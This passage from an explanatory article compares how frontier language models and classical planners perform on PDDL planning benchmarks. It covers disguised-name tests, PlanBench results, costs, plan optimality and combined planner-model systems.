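| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 284 children | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
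| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| Total | | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 solved one more task than LAMA overall, and its lead came from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 83 of the 90 tasks and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, GPT-5 solved 122 of 270 tasks and LAMA solved 171. Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow win follows a similar pattern, with Gemini ahead in Childsnack and Spanner and the planners clearly ahead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. The planners might have won if the eight domains had been different.

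Spanner is probably hard for planners because many of their heuristics simplify a problem by ignoring that actions can use things up. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner works only once. These heuristics treat a single spanner as enough for every nut, so the planner reaches the gate with too few and can't go back for more. Someone who understands the story will pick up every spanner on the way, and a language model can do the same. Childsnack has a similar trap, because a planner can waste the allergy-safe ingredients on children who could eat anything.

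Miconic has no such trap because the lift can take passengers in any order. LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks, but the longest plan has 1,438 steps. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step and independent errors would complete a plan of that length only 24% of the time. The models did complete several plans of more than 500 steps, so their error rates on some tasks must be very low.

### Recognising a puzzle under random names

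Disguising the names tests whether a model can work from the rules alone. This is how the stacking action from the three-block puzzle might look with invented names:

```
(:action kq3
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (vw8 ?x)
                     (zt1 ?x)
                     (zt1 ?y)
                     (not (= ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (rb5 ?x ?y)
               (not (vw8 ?x))
               (not (zt1 ?y))))
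```

For a planner, this is the same action as before. All the language models did worse with disguised names, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 tasks to 231, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer tasks overall, but it solved 23 more in four domains and 32 fewer in the other four, so the small drop in the total doesn't mean that the names hardly matter. Some of these changes may be chance, since each model had only one attempt.

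Corrêa and colleagues could read the reasoning that Gemini returned with its answers, which indicated that the model had recognised some of the disguised domains. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but recognition is plausible here because anyone who knows block puzzles well could identify the action above from its structure. Once the model recognises a domain, it can use what it remembers about it, such as that putting every block on the table first always works. The disguised tasks are therefore a weaker test of reasoning from unfamiliar rules than they seem, and tasks from newly invented domains would be a better test.

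Recognition is only part of the explanation, though. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) included a translation of the disguised names in GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the puzzles. A model also has to keep track of the blocks while using the strange names. Newer models are much better at this, but it takes them extra work. Gemini 2.5 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks it solved than on the ordinary ones.

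### What remains of "LLMs can't plan"

Much of the evidence for Kambhampati and colleagues' 2024 claim that language models can't plan by themselves came from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests that includes 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reviewed the results in September 2024, the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of these puzzles. No ordinary model solved even 5% of the puzzles in their disguised version.

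OpenAI had released o1-preview a week earlier. It solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The latter score fell to 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. Valmeekam and colleagues called this a big improvement and classed o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model".

If reasoning models are a separate category, the original claim that language models "can't plan" can still hold for older models, and GPT-3.5's score of zero fits it well. But developers can then no longer use the claim to decide whether they need an outer program. A reasoning model is still a language model, and in the competition study no verifier helped it while it wrote. The claim is therefore out of date as a prediction about what language models can do alone.

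The argument for outside checkers has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without VAL a user could not have reliably told its valid plans from its invalid ones. Models can also be wrong about whether a plan exists. When random strings replaced the names, o1-preview recognised only 16% of impossible block puzzles as unsolvable, and called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

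*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why models struggle with impossible tasks. The study gave models 1,040 questions on eight planning skills. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about which actions are possible and what each one changes, but helped little with whether a state can ever be reached or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. To recognize that a task is impossible, a model needs to know that the goal can't be reached.

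They also had the models keep files of unexplored states, visited states and dead ends, to imitate a search program. This setup didn't improve overall accuracy over ordinary written reasoning for seven of the eight models that could use it. The largest models had only 27 billion parameters, so frontier models may do better.

A model that plans alone may still search within its reply. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 might use something like MCTS rollouts, but they couldn't check because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning. This matters for the commenter's interpretable bridge because a programmer can record every state a planner examines, whereas a model's search leaves at most a text that may be incomplete.

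### The price of a plan

Valmeekam and colleagues compared prices as well as success rates because OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens even when it hides them. The last column shows the price divided by the share of ordinary block puzzles solved.

| System | Puzzles solved | Price of 100 attempts | Price per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97.8% | $42.12 | 43 cents |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | $3.69 | 6.5 cents |
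| GPT-4 | 34.3% | $1.80 | 5 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.6% | $0.44 | 0.8 cents |
| Fast Downward | 100% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

o1-mini did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these puzzles and cost eight times as much. But its extra reasoning helped on the disguised version of the puzzles, where it solved 19% and Claude solved at most 3%.

The bill was also hard to predict because users couldn't set how many reasoning tokens o1 used. The researchers spent nearly $1,900 on o1 models in less than a week. A longer version of the work, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model O1* (2025), reports a case study in which other ways of using extra computation did just as well for the same money.

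Prices have fallen since then. Corrêa and colleagues spent about $100 on GPT-5 and $9 on DeepSeek-R1 for the first version of their study. If those sums cover both the ordinary and the disguised tasks, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per attempt and 28 cents per solution, and DeepSeek-R1 cost about 4 cents per solution. Both models cost less per solution than o1-preview, even though most of their tasks were far larger.

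However, the researchers estimate that the models are still orders of magnitude less efficient than the planners. GPT-5 always answered within 30 minutes and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 10. DeepSeek-R1 took more than 30 minutes on a few disguised tasks and got all of them wrong.

Planning alone takes only one model call per attempt, but with so much reasoning inside that call, the count says little about the computation.

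### Valid plans and shortest plans

The competition study counted any valid plan as a solution, however long, but plan length matters if each step uses fuel or a worker's time. *On the Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang et al., 2024) had found that o1-preview often included unnecessary actions.

Newer models can sometimes find the shortest plan for very large puzzles. At Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on block puzzles in which the blocks for the new tower start in separate stacks. The bottom block of the new tower is already on the table. Taking a block and putting it down count as two actions, so the length of the shortest plan is

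```
2 × blocks in the way + 2 × (blocks in the new tower − 1)
```

Suppose the new tower has two blocks. Two other blocks lie on the first and one on the second. Removing those three blocks takes six actions and moving the second block onto the first takes two, for a total of eight.

Gemini found shortest plans for some puzzles with over 100 blocks in the new tower, while LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25. An A* planner solved none of the puzzles. But the planners had only 60 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 minutes in the competition study. The puzzles are also long but not difficult, since a few lines of code could find the shortest plan every time by clearing each block that the tower needs and then stacking them in order.

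Bohnet and colleagues report results on plan quality that are hard to reconcile. They write that Gemini's successful plans stayed exactly at the shortest length as the number of blocks in the new tower increased. But they also report that Gemini solved about 58% of those puzzles and only 21% with a shortest plan, which would make most of its valid plans too long. When two of the needed blocks started in the same stack, Gemini's success rate was about the same, but it found a shortest plan for only 10% of the puzzles, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long.

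Gemini also had a less clear limit than the classical planners. It failed on some puzzles but solved larger ones, so a user can't assume a plan is right just because the model has solved a larger task.

VAL can check that a plan works, but not that it is the shortest possible. To guarantee that, Pereira and colleagues went back to an outer program in LeanPlan, although three of the four had also written the competition study. LeanPlan's proofs still applied to test tasks with up to 57 times as many objects as its training tasks.

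### Using a planner and a model together

Newer models differ in how well they plan alone. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with a system in which they write PDDL for a planner. With the planner, GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of four PlanBench task sets and over 90% in the fourth, but it did much worse alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% with or without the planner. The gap between the models may partly depend on how much each one reasoned before answering, so it isn't necessarily a lasting difference in ability.

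A planner and a model can also take turns with only a simple connection between them. In the competition study, GPT-5 solved three Floortile tasks that LAMA couldn't. Together, the two solved at least 257 tasks, counting those three, LAMA's ten in Floortile, and the better of their two scores in every other domain. That is more than Gemini 3.1 Pro or the best planner solved alone. A short program could run LAMA first, send GPT-5 only the 156 tasks that LAMA failed, and check the answers with VAL.

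Instead of waiting for the planner to fail, a developer might want to predict which tasks a model can handle. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that the length of the shortest plan is easy to estimate but isn't enough to predict success. A decades-old heuristic ranked tasks by that length almost correctly. But when the researchers replaced the names in block puzzles, a language model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%, although the shortest plans hadn't changed. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more plans with malformed or impossible actions.

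The model's replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, so the size of that drop is weak evidence about frontier reasoning models. The developer still faces the same difficulty, because GPT-5 also solved fewer tasks when only the names changed. To decide which tasks to send to a model, the developer would have to test that model on similar tasks, with the names it will see in use.
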